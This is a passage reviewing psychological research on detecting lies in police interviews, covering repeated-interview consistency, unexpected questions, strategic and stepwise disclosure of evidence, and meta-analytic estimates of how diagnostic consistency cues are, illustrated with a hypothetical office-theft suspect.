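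Everyone had two interviews, each after a filler task of about ten minutes. Some students described the positions of the objects in words both times, some drew them both times, and some switched. The researchers compared positions only for objects that a student included in both interviews.

On average, 95% of the truth tellers' positions agreed, compared with 84% of the liars' (g of about 0.77). Truth tellers were equally consistent in every format. Liars were less consistent when they had to switch between words and pictures, but drawing twice was no harder for them than speaking twice, so the difficulty seems to come from switching rather than drawing.

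The methods the students reported help explain this. In the first interview, 94% of the truth tellers said they had recalled a mental image of the room. Only 2% of the liars said this, while 69% said they had put objects where they would logically be. Someone who has said that the mirror is to the right of the vase can repeat the sentence without picturing anything. To draw the room, they have to place both among a dozen other objects whose positions the sentence doesn't give.

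The liars' consistency also varied much more than the truth tellers' (a standard deviation of 0.20 compared with 0.07), so some liars were probably as consistent as honest students. The liars had also never seen the room, and Leins and colleagues think that liars who borrow a real experience, as Nora could with Monday's lunch, may switch formats as easily as honest people do.

### A surprise interview a week later

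Masip and colleagues combined several obstacles for the liar in their experiment with the stolen wallet. While preparing their alibis, the 24 guilty students asked the experimenter 215 questions, about nine each. Of these, 197 (92%) concerned central facts, such as what the tasks were, only five concerned peripheral facts, and 13 were irrelevant.

The interviewer then asked 16 specific questions that counted towards the results. Half were about central details, such as what the first task had been, and half were about peripheral ones, such as how many chairs the office had. The interviewer also set a timer and warned the students that slow answers would look suspicious, which put liars under the same kind of pressure as Walczyk's rapid questions. A second interview followed a week later, and only nine of the 48 students had considered that this might happen.

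The innocent students gave consistent answers to 89% of the questions and the guilty ones to 71%. The effect size (g) was about 1.1, much larger than in most experiments with repeated interviews, where liars can often repeat their earlier story.

The researchers had expected the guilty students to be least consistent about peripheral details, which they had not asked about, but the pattern did not quite match.

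| Question type | Innocent students | Guilty students |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 93% consistent | 67% consistent |
| Peripheral | 86% consistent | 76% consistent |

Masip and colleagues suggest that having to invent an answer can make it memorable. In other research, people who made up answers to unanswerable questions sometimes absorbed them into memory and gave them again later. Evasive answers probably also played a part. The guilty students replied to 39% of the peripheral questions with "I don't know" or something equally uninformative, and the researchers coded a repeated evasion as a consistent answer. When they reversed that rule, the gap between guilty and innocent students was about the same for both types of question.

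Checking the answers against the facts worked better than comparing them with each other. Guilty students answered at most 53% of the questions correctly and innocent students at least 65%, so accuracy classified everyone correctly, compared with 69% for consistency. A detective who already knows what was in the office therefore has little reason to repeat the questions a week later to check for consistency.

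The 22 interviewers did much worse than either method. They were right 54% of the time, recognising 71% of the honest students and 40% of the liars. None of them questioned the same student twice, so they had no chance to notice a changed answer.

The experiment has weaknesses besides its size and non-random groups. The researchers tested all the guilty students in the first two weeks and all the innocent ones in the next two. Each interviewer also questioned only guilty or only innocent students. The interviewers followed a script and didn't know who was guilty, but differences in how they asked the questions could still have affected the answers.

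### Teaching people to count

A statistical model made those classifications, but in a police station a person would have to make them. In *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018) gave the transcripts to 475 psychology students and 142 Spanish police officers. Each participant judged 12 suspects, half of them guilty, and saw each suspect's two sets of answers side by side.

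Most participants had to count something specific, such as consistent answers, and compare the total with a cut-off taken from the 2016 results. One group received the correct answers to check against, and another received no instructions.

| What the participants used | Students' accuracy | Officers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 65% | 60% |
| Consistent answers to central questions | 74% | 72% |
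| Their own judgment | 76% | 77% |
| Evasive answers | 87% | 85% |
| Consistency and evasive answers combined | 88% | 93% |
| The correct answers | 99% | 99% |

People who counted consistent answers were worse at judging who was lying than people who received no instructions. The counters found many inconsistencies in what honest suspects said about peripheral details, so they disbelieved too many of them. The people without instructions also relied heavily on consistency, and 90% mentioned it as a reason for their verdicts. But they considered other cues as well, such as how confident a suspect sounded and whether the suspect knew the answers.

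This is one of the few experiments in which the consistency heuristic seems to have helped the people who used it, because the researchers had designed the interviews to make liars inconsistent. The experiment mainly shows that people can apply the rule once someone has worked it out for them. It is weaker evidence of how the method would work on new suspects, because the participants judged the same 48 people whose answers had been used to set the cut-offs.

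### Follow-up questions and later accounts

An interview technique can also affect how consistent someone seems the next time. Dianiska and Meissner sent students on a scavenger hunt through two areas of a university campus. In the interview that followed, the students described one area truthfully, kept quiet about the other, and made up a visit to a third. The interviewer then either asked for each story again in reverse order or asked three follow-up questions about details the student had mentioned. A week later, the 70 students interviewed this way gave a free description of both the real visit and the invented one.

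The students repeated about 20 details of the true story and 17 of the false one, a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. The true stories were longer, so part of the difference may come from having more details to repeat. The true and false stories did not differ in how many details the students dropped or added.

The interviewer's technique had a much bigger effect on omissions. Students who had answered follow-up questions left out many more details than those who had told their stories in reverse. The averages are about 20 and 5 in the article's text, while its table implies about 16 and 9, but the direction is the same. The follow-up questions had probably drawn out trivial details, such as almost bumping into a girl, which few people would think to mention again a week later. If Nora answers every follow-up question on Tuesday, there will be more details she could leave out on Thursday,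 whether or not she is honest.

Lying also seems to have made the students remember the truth less accurately. At the end, the experimenters asked everyone to describe truthfully both areas they had visited. Accuracy on the key facts was 46% for the area they had been truthful about and 33% for the one they had kept quiet about. Dianiska and Meissner think the students may have had less practice at recalling the second area, or may have suppressed it in order to lie. Suppose Tom covers for Nora on Tuesday and decides a week later to tell the truth. His honest account of that lunch hour may be thin and partly wrong, and the detective may conclude that he is still lying.

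### Honest people who can't answer

Unexpected questions may be hard for truth tellers too. The technique depends on such questions making the interview harder for liars but not for honest people, who can answer from memory. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, tested this with 120 people. Half crossed a campus to collect box files from another building. The others received the same instructions and a map, and had five minutes to prepare a story about having done it.

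An interviewer asked everyone five predictable questions, then five more that were either predictable too or unexpected. The unexpected questions were about planning the task or about space and time, such as where the boxes had stood in relation to the door. Liars found the interviews harder, rating their difficulty 4.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.3 for truth tellers. Unexpected questions raised the average rating from 2.8 to 3.7, and by about the same amount for both groups.

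This counts against the usual explanation of why the technique works, but the technique itself may still work. An honest person can find a question hard and still match a friend's answer or repeat their own. In the experiment by Leins and colleagues, truth tellers stayed consistent even when they had to switch from words to pictures.

A good question still has to be about something that honest people noticed. Masip and colleagues ran a preliminary study and kept the peripheral questions that people answered fairly well. A detective would need another way to choose questions. Masip and colleagues give the example of a case from Michigan in 2000, in which police arrested three teenagers for the murder of Justin Mello during a robbery at a pizza place. Two of the teenagers confessed but later recanted, saying that the police had coerced them. Several people said that the three had been at a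 party miles away. The two who confessed spent more than six months in prison before the real killer admitted the crime.

Masip and colleagues suggest that the police could have asked the other guests about the party, picked out the details that most of them remembered, and questioned the teenage suspects about those. This is a sensible way to choose questions, and it would have given the suspects a fair chance to show that they had been there. But good answers might not have freed them, because the police already had witnesses to the alibi and did not take those witnesses seriously because of the confessions.

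Some honest people would do badly even on well-chosen questions. Masip and colleagues advise special care with suspects who have poor memories or low intelligence, or who are very anxious or suggestible, because they may give evasive or inconsistent answers while telling the truth.

### Answering "I don't know"

A liar can answer any unexpected question by claiming not to remember. If Nora says she didn't notice where the door was, Tom can't contradict her, and she has no invented detail to remember until Thursday.

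Not answering is also risky for a liar, because it may seem like avoiding the question, as Liu, Granhag and colleagues (2010) point out in *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung*, a study of lying children aged 10 to 12. In the wallet experiment, guilty students gave evasive answers to 28% of the questions and innocent students to 6%, a diagnostic value for lying of nearly 5. On central questions the figures were 17% and 1%. Evasive answers also distinguished the groups in the first interview, so a detective could use them without arranging a second.

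However, evasive answers are suspicious only when an honest person would know the answer. The innocent students had left the office minutes before the first interview. If the police question someone a month after an ordinary lunch, that person may honestly say "I don't remember" to most questions about the room, and a detective using the 2016 cut-off would suspect them. A question with a false premise causes a similar problem. If the office had no poster and the interviewer asks which wall it was on, "There was no poster" is the right answer.

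### Computers, readers and interviewers

How much the technique improves lie detection depends on whether people or statistical methods make the judgment. A pooled analysis by Vrij and colleagues found that methods designed to make lying mentally harder, including unexpected questions, led to correct classifications 71% of the time, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Levine and colleagues objected that the analysis had combined human judgments with statistical classifications of coded transcripts. When they separated the two, the statistical classifications were right 78% of the time and the human judges 62%.

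These figures are not interchangeable, because a statistical model learns from people whose guilt the researchers already know, and a detective doesn't have that information. An even mix of 78% and 62% results would average 70%, so the 71% may not be a good estimate of what either a model or a person can do.

Parkhouse and Ormerod asked their ten interviewers to judge, straight after each interview, whether the person had lied. The table shows how often they were right. Each row covers 20 truth tellers and 20 liars.

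| Last five questions | Truth tellers | Liars | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 75% | 20% | 48% |
| About planning | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| About space and time | 75% | 55% | 65% |

Questions about planning didn't help. The 65% accuracy for questions about space and time was not significantly better than guessing, although with 40 interviews the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Interviewers caught 11 of the 20 liars with the space and time questions and only 4 of 20 with predictable ones. In a second experiment, other people read the transcripts and were more accurate when the questions had been unexpected, especially when they were about space and time.

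Unlike a reader, an interviewer has to think about the next question while listening to the current answer. The interviewers also met each person only once and alone, so they could not compare two accounts. Vrij and colleagues had found that unexpected questions worked best when such a comparison was possible. The experiment is therefore better evidence about interviewers' intuition than about consistency.

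Other studies have found no effect even in carefully coded answers. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, some people planned to install a computer virus and others a harmless presentation program. Truth tellers' and liars' answers did not differ in detail or plausibility, and unexpected questions only made the answers longer. Earlier experiments on plans had found that liars gave less detail when the questions surprised them.

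The failures most relevant to consistency came in an experiment on future plans by Granhag, Mac Giolla and colleagues and a similar one by Mac Giolla and Granhag. In both, liars were about as consistent as truth tellers even on unexpected questions. Masip and colleagues suggest two reasons. The researchers asked the same unexpected questions in every interview, so they surprised the liars only in the first. The interviews also followed one another almost immediately, so the liars had little time to forget what they had made up.

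If that is right, the detective should ask Nora once on Tuesday where the door was and not mention it again for at least a week. Even then, she may remember her answer, as many of the guilty students did.

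## Comparing the account with evidence

So far, the detective has compared a suspect's statements only with her other statements or her partner's. Suppose the stolen laptop was in a briefcase in the manager's room, and the police found Nora's fingerprint on the briefcase. Nora can rehearse a story and agree on it with Tom, but she can't make it fit a fingerprint she doesn't know about.

In 2018, Blair, Reimer and Levine argued that deception research had blurred two ideas that philosophers have long kept apart. An account has coherence if it agrees with itself and correspondence if it agrees with known facts. Comparing what a suspect says on Tuesday and Thursday tests coherence, while comparing the story with fingerprint evidence tests correspondence. Blair and his colleagues concluded from earlier research that coherence is not much use for detecting lies in general, but that correspondence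 is quite useful.

Four studies examined how people use correspondence, the fit between an account and the known facts. Judges paid close attention to it, and the more mismatches an account contained, the fewer judges believed it. This is a better habit than distrusting every change in a story, but it only works if the liar's account contains mismatches. A liar who knows what the police know can avoid them, so the value of a fingerprint, for example, depends on when the suspect learns about it.

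### Why the detective holds the fingerprint back

Strategic Use of Evidence (SUE) is an interviewing technique in which the interviewer withholds evidence until the suspect has given an account, or discloses it in steps. Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and other psychologists in Gothenburg developed it in the early 2000s. It relies on guilty and innocent people treating incriminating facts differently.

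A guilty Nora knows that having been in the manager's room looks bad. If she thinks the police can't place her there, she will probably leave the room out when the detective asks about her day, and deny having been there if he asks directly. Hartwig compares the omission to the way people and animals avoid a threat, and the denial to the way they escape one that is already present. She offers this explanation after the fact, and her experiments did not test it.

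In the innocent version, Nora went into the room at ten o'clock to fetch printer paper and moved the briefcase out of the way. She has no obvious reason to hide this, and she probably expects the truth to help her. When Hartwig asked 82 mock suspects whether they had convinced their interrogator, 83% of the innocent and 51% of the guilty thought they had. Many of the innocent suspects said, in effect, that the interrogator could see they were innocent.

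In an overview (*Scientific Interrogation*, 2025), Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues, including Granhag and Hartwig, advise using the technique with evidence that suggests guilt without proving it. If a camera had filmed Nora taking the laptop, the detective would not need to test her honesty, and a fingerprint on her own keyboard would not suggest guilt. The print on the briefcase is useful because a thief would probably have left one and an innocent colleague might have.

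Police often begin by presenting the evidence instead. Richard Leo, who studied 182 American interrogations in the 1990s, found that this was the typical opening, and some interrogation manuals recommend it. Experience doesn't seem to make up for the lack of a method. Hartwig gave 30 Swedish investigators, with an average of nearly 22 years in the police, a case file on a mock drug deal and let them question a suspect however they liked. They judged 57% of the suspects correctly, the same share as when they watched a colleague's interview on video.

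### One fingerprint, three interviews

To see what the timing changes, suppose the manager had bought the briefcase the evening before, so the fingerprint must date from Tuesday.

With early disclosure, the detective begins by telling Nora that her fingerprint was on the briefcase. If she is guilty, she now knows what her story has to explain. She says she went in for printer paper at ten and moved the briefcase out of the way, which is what she would say if she were innocent. The detective has no more evidence to test her story against and can judge her only by her manner. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews*, a review with advice for police trainers, warns that presenting too much evidence early often produces unreliable statements and can help liars be convincing.

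With late disclosure, the detective first asks Nora to describe her whole day. An innocent Nora may not think the printer paper is worth mentioning. He then asks narrower questions that don't reveal the fingerprint, such as whether she went into the manager's room, saw a briefcase there or touched it. The innocent Nora says she moved the briefcase, while the guilty Nora says she was never in the room.

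Before he mentions the print, he also has to rule out other explanations. He might ask whether she had seen the manager carrying anything new that day, or had held anything for him. Otherwise, once she hears about the print, the guilty Nora can say she held the briefcase for the manager in the lift. If she has already said she never saw the briefcase, that excuse contradicts her account.

In stepwise disclosure, the detective reveals a piece of evidence, such as a fingerprint, a little at a time. Granhag's Evidence Framing Matrix sorts descriptions of evidence by how strong the source sounds and how precise the claim is.

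| | Vague claim | Precise claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weak source | "We have information that you were near the manager's room." | "We have information that you handled the manager's briefcase." |
| Strong source | "We have fingerprints that place you in the manager's room." | "We have your fingerprint from the manager's briefcase." |

The detective reveals the evidence in stages, from the least specific to the most specific. Suppose the guilty Nora has said she stayed at her desk until lunch. When she hears that someone has information placing her near the manager's room, she says she went to the photocopier. When she hears about fingerprints in the room, she says she went in for printer paper. When she hears about the briefcase, she says she must have moved it. Her final story fits all the evidence and matches the one an innocent Nora would have told, but she reached it only after three corrections.

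She could instead deny everything at each step. Her story would stay coherent but contradict the evidence more and more plainly. A liar in this position can stay consistent with the evidence or with her earlier answers, but not both. If Nora were innocent and had mentioned the briefcase when the detective first asked about it, she would have nothing to correct, so the steps would add little.

### The shop and the police trainees

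Hartwig's experiment, a mock theft from a briefcase in a shop, was the first on the timing of evidence disclosure. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues published it in 2005 as *Detecting Deception Via Strategic Disclosure of Evidence*. The 58 suspects returned a week after visiting the shop and were interviewed by an interrogator who revealed the evidence either at the beginning or at the end.

When the interrogator revealed the evidence at the beginning of the interview, liars and truth tellers were equally consistent with it. The two groups mentioned the incriminating facts equally often when talking freely and rarely contradicted them when answering questions. When the interrogator held the evidence back, liars mentioned these facts less often than truth tellers and contradicted them more.

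The researchers then showed the recordings to 116 students. Those who watched late disclosure judged 62% of the suspects correctly, compared with 43% for those who watched early disclosure. The difference was significant, but with so few observers neither figure is far enough from 50% to rule out guessing. The students who watched late disclosure recognised about two-thirds of the liars but only just over half of the truth tellers. Hartwig suggests that they treated contradicting the evidence as a sign of lying but did not treat agreeing with it as a sign of honesty.

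Other researchers have repeated the shop experiment with broadly similar results. In a 2012 version, truth tellers were more consistent with the evidence than liars even when they heard it early, but the gap was wider when they heard it late. In a similar mock crime with 12- to 14-year-olds, late disclosure made liars less consistent with the most incriminating piece of evidence.

In 2006 Hartwig and her colleagues published a test of whether interrogators could learn the technique. Half of 82 police trainees had about three hours of training in reading a case file for incriminating details and planning questions around them. If a witness had seen the suspect's car near the crime scene, for example, they learned to ask whether the suspect had a car, what it looked like and where it had been that day, all before mentioning the witness. Each trainee then questioned one mock suspect. The percentages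 in Hartwig's thesis correspond to these counts:

| Interrogators | Liars recognised | Truth tellers recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 18 of 21 | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Untrained | 11 of 20 | 12 of 21 | 56% |

Trained interrogators judged 86% of liars and 15% of truth tellers to be lying, a diagnostic value of 5.7. The value for untrained interrogators was only 1.3. Training the interrogators led liars to contradict the evidence more often but did not have this effect on truth tellers. Trained interrogators were also more likely to judge a suspect a liar the more the suspect contradicted the evidence, while untrained interrogators' judgments showed no such relationship.

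An accuracy of 85% is far above what people usually achieve, but with 41 trained interrogators the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 93%. Hartwig did not test the trainees again later, so the benefit may have faded. In a later study by Luke and colleagues, which Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues describe, trained American law enforcement officers judged 65% of suspects correctly, compared with 43% for untrained officers, who did slightly worse than guessing. The training therefore added about 22 percentage points, compared with 29 in Sweden. Luke and colleagues suggested that experienced officers may be harder to teach than novices because they already have their own ways of interviewing.

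### Open and closed questions

The technique combines a free account with specific questions, so either part could explain its results. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting deception in suspects*, tested the parts separately by interviewing 96 mock suspects with open questions only, closed questions only or both. Overall, liars contradicted the evidence more than truth tellers did. The gap was smallest with open questions only and widest with closed questions only.

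This is probably because a liar can answer an open question truthfully and still leave out what matters. If the detective asks Nora what she did on Tuesday morning, she can describe the emails she wrote and never mention the manager's room. An innocent Nora might leave out the room too, because fetching paper seems trivial. If he asks whether she touched the briefcase, she has to admit it, deny it or claim not to remember.

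The detective still shouldn't begin with closed questions. If the detective asks directly about a briefcase, Nora may guess what the police have found. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues recommend a funnel, in which the interviewer asks gradually narrower questions and then presents the evidence. Starting with a free account lets the guilty Nora omit the room before she has any hint that it matters, and lets the innocent Nora mention it unprompted.

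### Disclosure in steps

*Eliciting Cues to Deception by Tactical Disclosure of Evidence* (Granhag, Strömwall and colleagues, 2013) reported the bookshop experiment, the first test of the matrix. Innocent participants' statements fitted the evidence better than thieves' did whether the interviewer disclosed it early, late or in steps, but the gap was widest with steps. The thieves also contradicted themselves most when the interviewer used steps, which is consistent with some of them changing their stories to fit each new disclosure.

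Granhag and his colleagues then tried the same three methods on groups of three. All the groups went into a room to check some reference numbers, and half also stole something from a package there. The liars contradicted the evidence significantly more than the truth tellers only when the interviewer disclosed it in steps. Members of lying groups also agreed with one another less than members of honest groups, but only when the interviewer disclosed the evidence at the end or in steps. This makes sense if each member adjusted a shared story without knowing how the others were adjusting theirs.

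In experiments up to 2012, liars and truth tellers differed by about 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations when interviewers disclosed the evidence late, and by more than 0.8 when they disclosed it step by step. However, the stepwise figures came from only two experiments, both by the team that developed the method.

Granhag and other researchers published an experiment in 2014 with a less encouraging result. In it, 86 students picked up either bomb materials or a book, spoke to someone in a library and delivered the package to another room. Their movements created nine pieces of evidence, three for each place. The interviewer revealed all nine at the start, all nine at the end, or three at a time after asking about each place.

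| When the interviewer revealed the evidence | How much more liars contradicted it, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| At the start | 0.65 |
| After each place | 0.93 |
| At the end | 1.61 |

Late disclosure gave the widest gap between liars and innocent suspects in consistency with the evidence, but the overall test did not find a significant difference among the three methods. Gradual disclosure narrowed the gap mainly because innocent suspects became less consistent, although the researchers had expected it to help liars adapt. They speculate that innocent people grew wary once they learned the police had evidence against them, and distanced themselves from places they had every right to be.

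Differences between the two kinds of gradual disclosure may explain much of the disagreement. With the matrix, the detective describes one fact more and more precisely after the suspect has given an account of it. In the 2014 experiment, the interviewer revealed everything about the first place before asking about the second, so suspects knew early that the police had fingerprints and witnesses. If the detective told an innocent Nora everything he knew about the manager's room and then asked about the kitchen, she might become guarded about the kitchen too.

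Polman, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies*, varied the strength of the evidence as well as when the interviewer disclosed it. They interviewed 101 people by video call, all playing thieves who were trying to seem innocent. Participants contradicted both the evidence and themselves more often when the interviewer disclosed the evidence late than when the interviewer disclosed it early. The strength of the evidence had no clear effect, but this was a weak test because participants did not consistently see the stronger evidence as stronger. Every participant played a guilty suspect, so the study also can't show whether late disclosure would have affected innocent people.

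### Practising on simulated suspects

Role-playing with a trainer is expensive, and the trainer may not behave like a real suspect. Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language model based AI suspects to train strategic use*, let interviewers practise on two suspects simulated by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. The model's instructions were to omit or deny incriminating facts until the interviewer cited a strong source, and then to admit them. But in a check before the experiment, one simulated suspect admitted the facts in only 19 of the 32 answers where its instructions called for an admission.

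The 78 interviewers were ordinary people in China. A third of them read and watched instructions on the technique, a third did the same and then questioned both simulated suspects with feedback after each interview, and a third had no training. Each then interviewed a real person by video for up to ten minutes about a bomb in a backpack at a railway station. Half of the interviewees played the bomber, and the other half played someone who had innocently left a backpack there.

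| Training | Average contradictions of the evidence, liars | Average contradictions of the evidence, truth tellers | Liars recognised | Truth tellers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and practice | 4.46 | 0.15 | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Instructions only | 4.46 | 0.77 | 10 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| None | 1.46 | 0.38 | 9 of 13 | 3 of 13 |

Overall accuracy was 88.5% with practice, 61.5% with instructions only and 46.2% without training. Almost all of the improvement came from believing more truth tellers. Interviewers in all three groups caught about the same number of liars, but the untrained ones disbelieved 10 of the 13 truth tellers. The improvement with truth tellers is surprising because both simulated suspects were liars. Perhaps the interviewers learned to recognize a liar's contradictions and became more willing to believe suspects who didn't contradict themselves.

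Li and colleagues are cautious about the benefit of practice. The group that practised was more accurate than the group that only had instructions, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Those who practised did not use the matrix more often, and neither their use of it nor the cues they reported relying on accounted for their better judgments. Each cell in the table contains only 13 interviews.

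The researchers counted answers such as "I can't remember exactly" as inconsistent with the evidence, which made sense in an experiment where they knew who was lying. The truth tellers had learned their story from a text and a video the day before, so they had little to forget. The researchers also mention others' warning that treating missing information as a contradiction could strengthen interviewers' assumption that a suspect is guilty.

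### Reviews of the technique

In *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, Oleszkiewicz and Watson (2021) pooled the experiments on when to disclose evidence. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones, and did so more often after late or gradual disclosure than after early disclosure. However, the reviewers saw signs that small studies had produced larger effects than big ones, a pattern that often means small studies with weak results went unpublished. They advise considerable caution about the size of some effects.

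The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, because several teams have found it in studies of theft and mock terrorism, and with suspects of different ages. It also has a simple explanation, which is that people can't adapt their story to facts they don't know about.

### When an innocent person contradicts the evidence

The technique works better in the laboratory than it would in a police station. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of guilty suspects and 10% of innocent ones deny touching the briefcase when the detective asks before revealing the fingerprint. The next table shows how different complications change how strongly a denial indicates guilt.

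| Situation | Guilty suspects who deny | Innocent suspects who deny | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complications | 80% | 10% | 8.0 |
| One innocent suspect in five is hiding something else | 80% | 24% | 3.3 |
| One innocent suspect in five has forgotten the briefcase or never touched it | 80% | 28% | 2.9 |
| Half of the guilty suspects expect the print and explain it | 40% | 10% | 4.0 |
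| All three complications | 40% | 42% | 0.95 |

The second row assumes that innocent people with a secret deny touching the briefcase as often as guilty ones. A denial is still useful evidence with any one of the complications, but it would be worthless with all of them together. Nobody knows the real percentages, and they probably vary widely from case to case.

Innocent suspects in most of these experiments had run a harmless errand, so they had nothing to conceal. Suppose Nora went into the manager's room to look up a colleague's salary. She didn't take the laptop, but she would leave the room out of her account, deny entering it when the detective asked, and perhaps change her story when he revealed the fingerprint. If he concluded from these lies that she had stolen the laptop, he would be wrong. The technique detects that someone is hiding a connection to the evidence, but that connection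 may have nothing to do with the crime.

Forgetting can produce the same pattern. Moving a briefcase takes two seconds, and few people would remember it a month later. If Nora is innocent and wrongly says she didn't touch it, she is mistaken about something trivial, but it is the one fact the police can check. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues advise interviewers to point out a contradiction and ask for an explanation without accusing the suspect. The detective could also note whether Nora flatly denied touching the briefcase or only said she didn't think she had.

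The evidence may be wrong. Blair and colleagues define correspondence as agreement with known facts, but a detective usually has only evidence, such as a witness's memory or a laboratory's opinion about a smudged print. If the print belongs to someone else, an innocent Nora contradicts the evidence by telling the truth. Such errors are likely to be more common among innocent suspects than among suspects in general, because a mistaken fingerprint match or witness may be why the police suspect an innocent person. Hartwig mentions a man in New Jersey who spent nine years in prison for rape before a DNA test cleared him. He was convicted partly because investigators believed he had lied about where he was.

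An interview can also help test the evidence. In *Proximity-Based Evidence Disclosure*, Oleszkiewicz, Madfors and colleagues combined laboratory research with the experience of homicide and robbery investigators, because they think laboratory methods need adapting before police use them. In an article on the approach, Madfors, Oleszkiewicz and Jones suggest that interviewers may be readier to ask for clarification about a piece of evidence once they have learned to present it in a way that backs up its reliability. With Nora, the detective might ask who else uses the room and whether she shares a desk with anyone. Her answers could help him find out whose print it is, so he would be checking the fingerprint evidence as well as her account.

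### Liars who expect the evidence

If Nora is guilty and has read about the technique, she might assume that the police have found every trace she could have left. She would then volunteer that she fetched printer paper and moved the briefcase, even if the detective had not mentioned fingerprints. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues report that suspects tend to be more forthcoming when they think the interviewer has strong evidence, and Luke and colleagues reported in 2014 that just knowing evidence might exist has this effect.

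This tactic is risky for the liar. If the police have no fingerprint, Nora has placed herself at the scene of the theft for no reason. She also has to guess which traces exist, so she may explain the briefcase and forget the camera in the corridor. A liar who explains everything will say many true things, which the detective can use even if he never catches her in a contradiction.

Many liars don't need to anticipate the evidence because most of their account is true. *The interaction of truthful and deceptive information* (2019) cites two studies in which 67% and 86% of liars based their account on a real experience. In its own experiment, 144 students described two errands after running both, one or neither. Lies about one errand contained more detail when the student had really run the other than when both were invented. If Nora describes Monday's lunch as if it happened on Tuesday, only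 evidence about the day can expose the lie. The detective should therefore ask where she was at ten past one on Tuesday before he mentions the street camera.

Lawyers also object to withholding evidence. They say that they can't advise a client properly if they don't know what the police have, that the tactic increases the pressure on people in custody, and that it damages relations between lawyers and police. A lawyer who knows nothing about the evidence may well advise Nora not to answer questions. If she takes that advice, the detective has no account to compare with the fingerprint. Li and colleagues did not let their mock suspects stay silent, because no interviewing technique works on a person who won't speak.

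## How accurate consistency cues are

If Nora does answer questions and the detective finds a discrepancy, he needs to know how much it should change his mind. The averages in *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* are a better guide than any single experiment, because most experiments are small and their results often disagree. This preprint reports four meta-analyses, one for each kind of consistency. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. Together, the four draw on 257 effect sizes from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants.

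### The four averages

A positive g in the table means that liars were less consistent than truth tellers.

| Kind of consistency | g | p-value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-statement | 0.22 | .026 | 1.90 in favour of a difference |
| Between-statement | 0.05 | .570 | 9.69 in favour of no difference |
| Within-group | 0.39 | .242 | 1.43 in favour of no difference |
| Statement-evidence | 1.38 | below .001 | infinite, in favour of a difference |

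A Bayes factor measures how many times as probable the data are under one hypothesis as under another. The 9.69 means these results are nearly ten times as probable if liars and truth tellers are equally consistent between statements as if they differ. Someone who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 91% sure there is no difference. The value reported as infinite was presumably too large for the software to print.

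The between-statement result is the most damaging to the consistency heuristic, because the Bayes factor gives positive support for no difference.

The within-group average looks larger than the within-statement average but is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval, estimated from the p-value, is roughly −0.3 to 1.0, so lying partners could be anywhere from slightly more consistent with each other than honest partners to much less consistent. Differences between adult and child pairs may explain some of this uncertainty.

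The difference in within-statement consistency is statistically significant, but a Bayes factor of 1.90 would only move someone from 50% to 66% sure that the difference exists. The researchers call the effect small and fragile, and say that rare contradictions account for most of it.

They also examined whether the results depended on the delay between statements, the chance to rehearse, the interviewing method and the timing of evidence disclosure. In their summary they single out disclosure timing, reporting that the gap in statement-evidence consistency was larger when interviewers disclosed the evidence late or gradually rather than early.

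An average can hide large differences between interviews. Masip and colleagues found a gap of about 1.1 between statements when they surprised students with a second interview a week later, but the children who had only imagined a magic show were more consistent than those who had seen it. The average of 0.05 describes only the interviews researchers have studied, so it doesn't prove that a well-designed second interview is useless.

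### From g to one suspect

If the scores of liars and truth tellers follow bell curves with the same spread, a simple formula turns g into a probability:

chance that a random liar looks less consistent than a random truth teller = Φ(g ÷ √2)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. We divide by √2 because both people's scores vary, which makes the difference between them more variable than either score alone. For statement-evidence consistency, 1.38 ÷ 1.41 is 0.98, and 84% of the curve lies below 0.98.

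This figure slightly overstates the cue's accuracy in practice, because it assumes the task is to pick the liar from a pair of one liar and one truth teller. A detective usually has only one person to judge. If he sets a cut-off for consistency halfway between the two groups' averages, he will be right with probability Φ(g ÷ 2).

| Kind of consistency | Random liar looks less consistent | Verdicts correct with a midpoint cut-off | Diagnostic value of falling below the cut-off |
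|---|---|---|---|
| Within-statement | 56% | 54% | 1.2 |
| Between-statement | 51% | 51% | 1.0 |
| Within-group | 61% | 58% | 1.4 |
| Statement-evidence | 84% | 75% | 3.1 |

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of hundreds of studies found that judges with no special method tell lies from truths with about 54% accuracy. Even if within-statement consistency were measured perfectly and used with the best cut-off, it would be no more accurate than these judges.

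The formula is less reliable when scores don't follow a bell curve. In the experiment with simulated suspects, truth tellers interviewed by people who had practised averaged only 0.15 contradictions of the evidence, so nearly all must have had none. When most truth tellers score zero, one clear contradiction may be stronger evidence of lying than the table suggests.

### When few people are lying

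The 75% figure holds whatever share of people are lying, but what a low score means depends on that share. Suppose the laptop disappeared from a large company, and police interview 1,000 employees before telling them that a door log recorded their movements. 100 of them lie and 900 tell the truth.

With the midpoint cut-off, the police flag 75 of the 100 liars. They also flag 225 of the 900 honest employees, so only one in four of the people they flag is lying. If they had believed everyone, they would have been right 90% of the time instead of 75%, but they would have caught no liars.

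Being flagged still raises the chance that an employee is lying from 10% to 25%, and passing lowers it to about 4%. That helps the police decide whom to interview again, but it is far too weak to justify an arrest.

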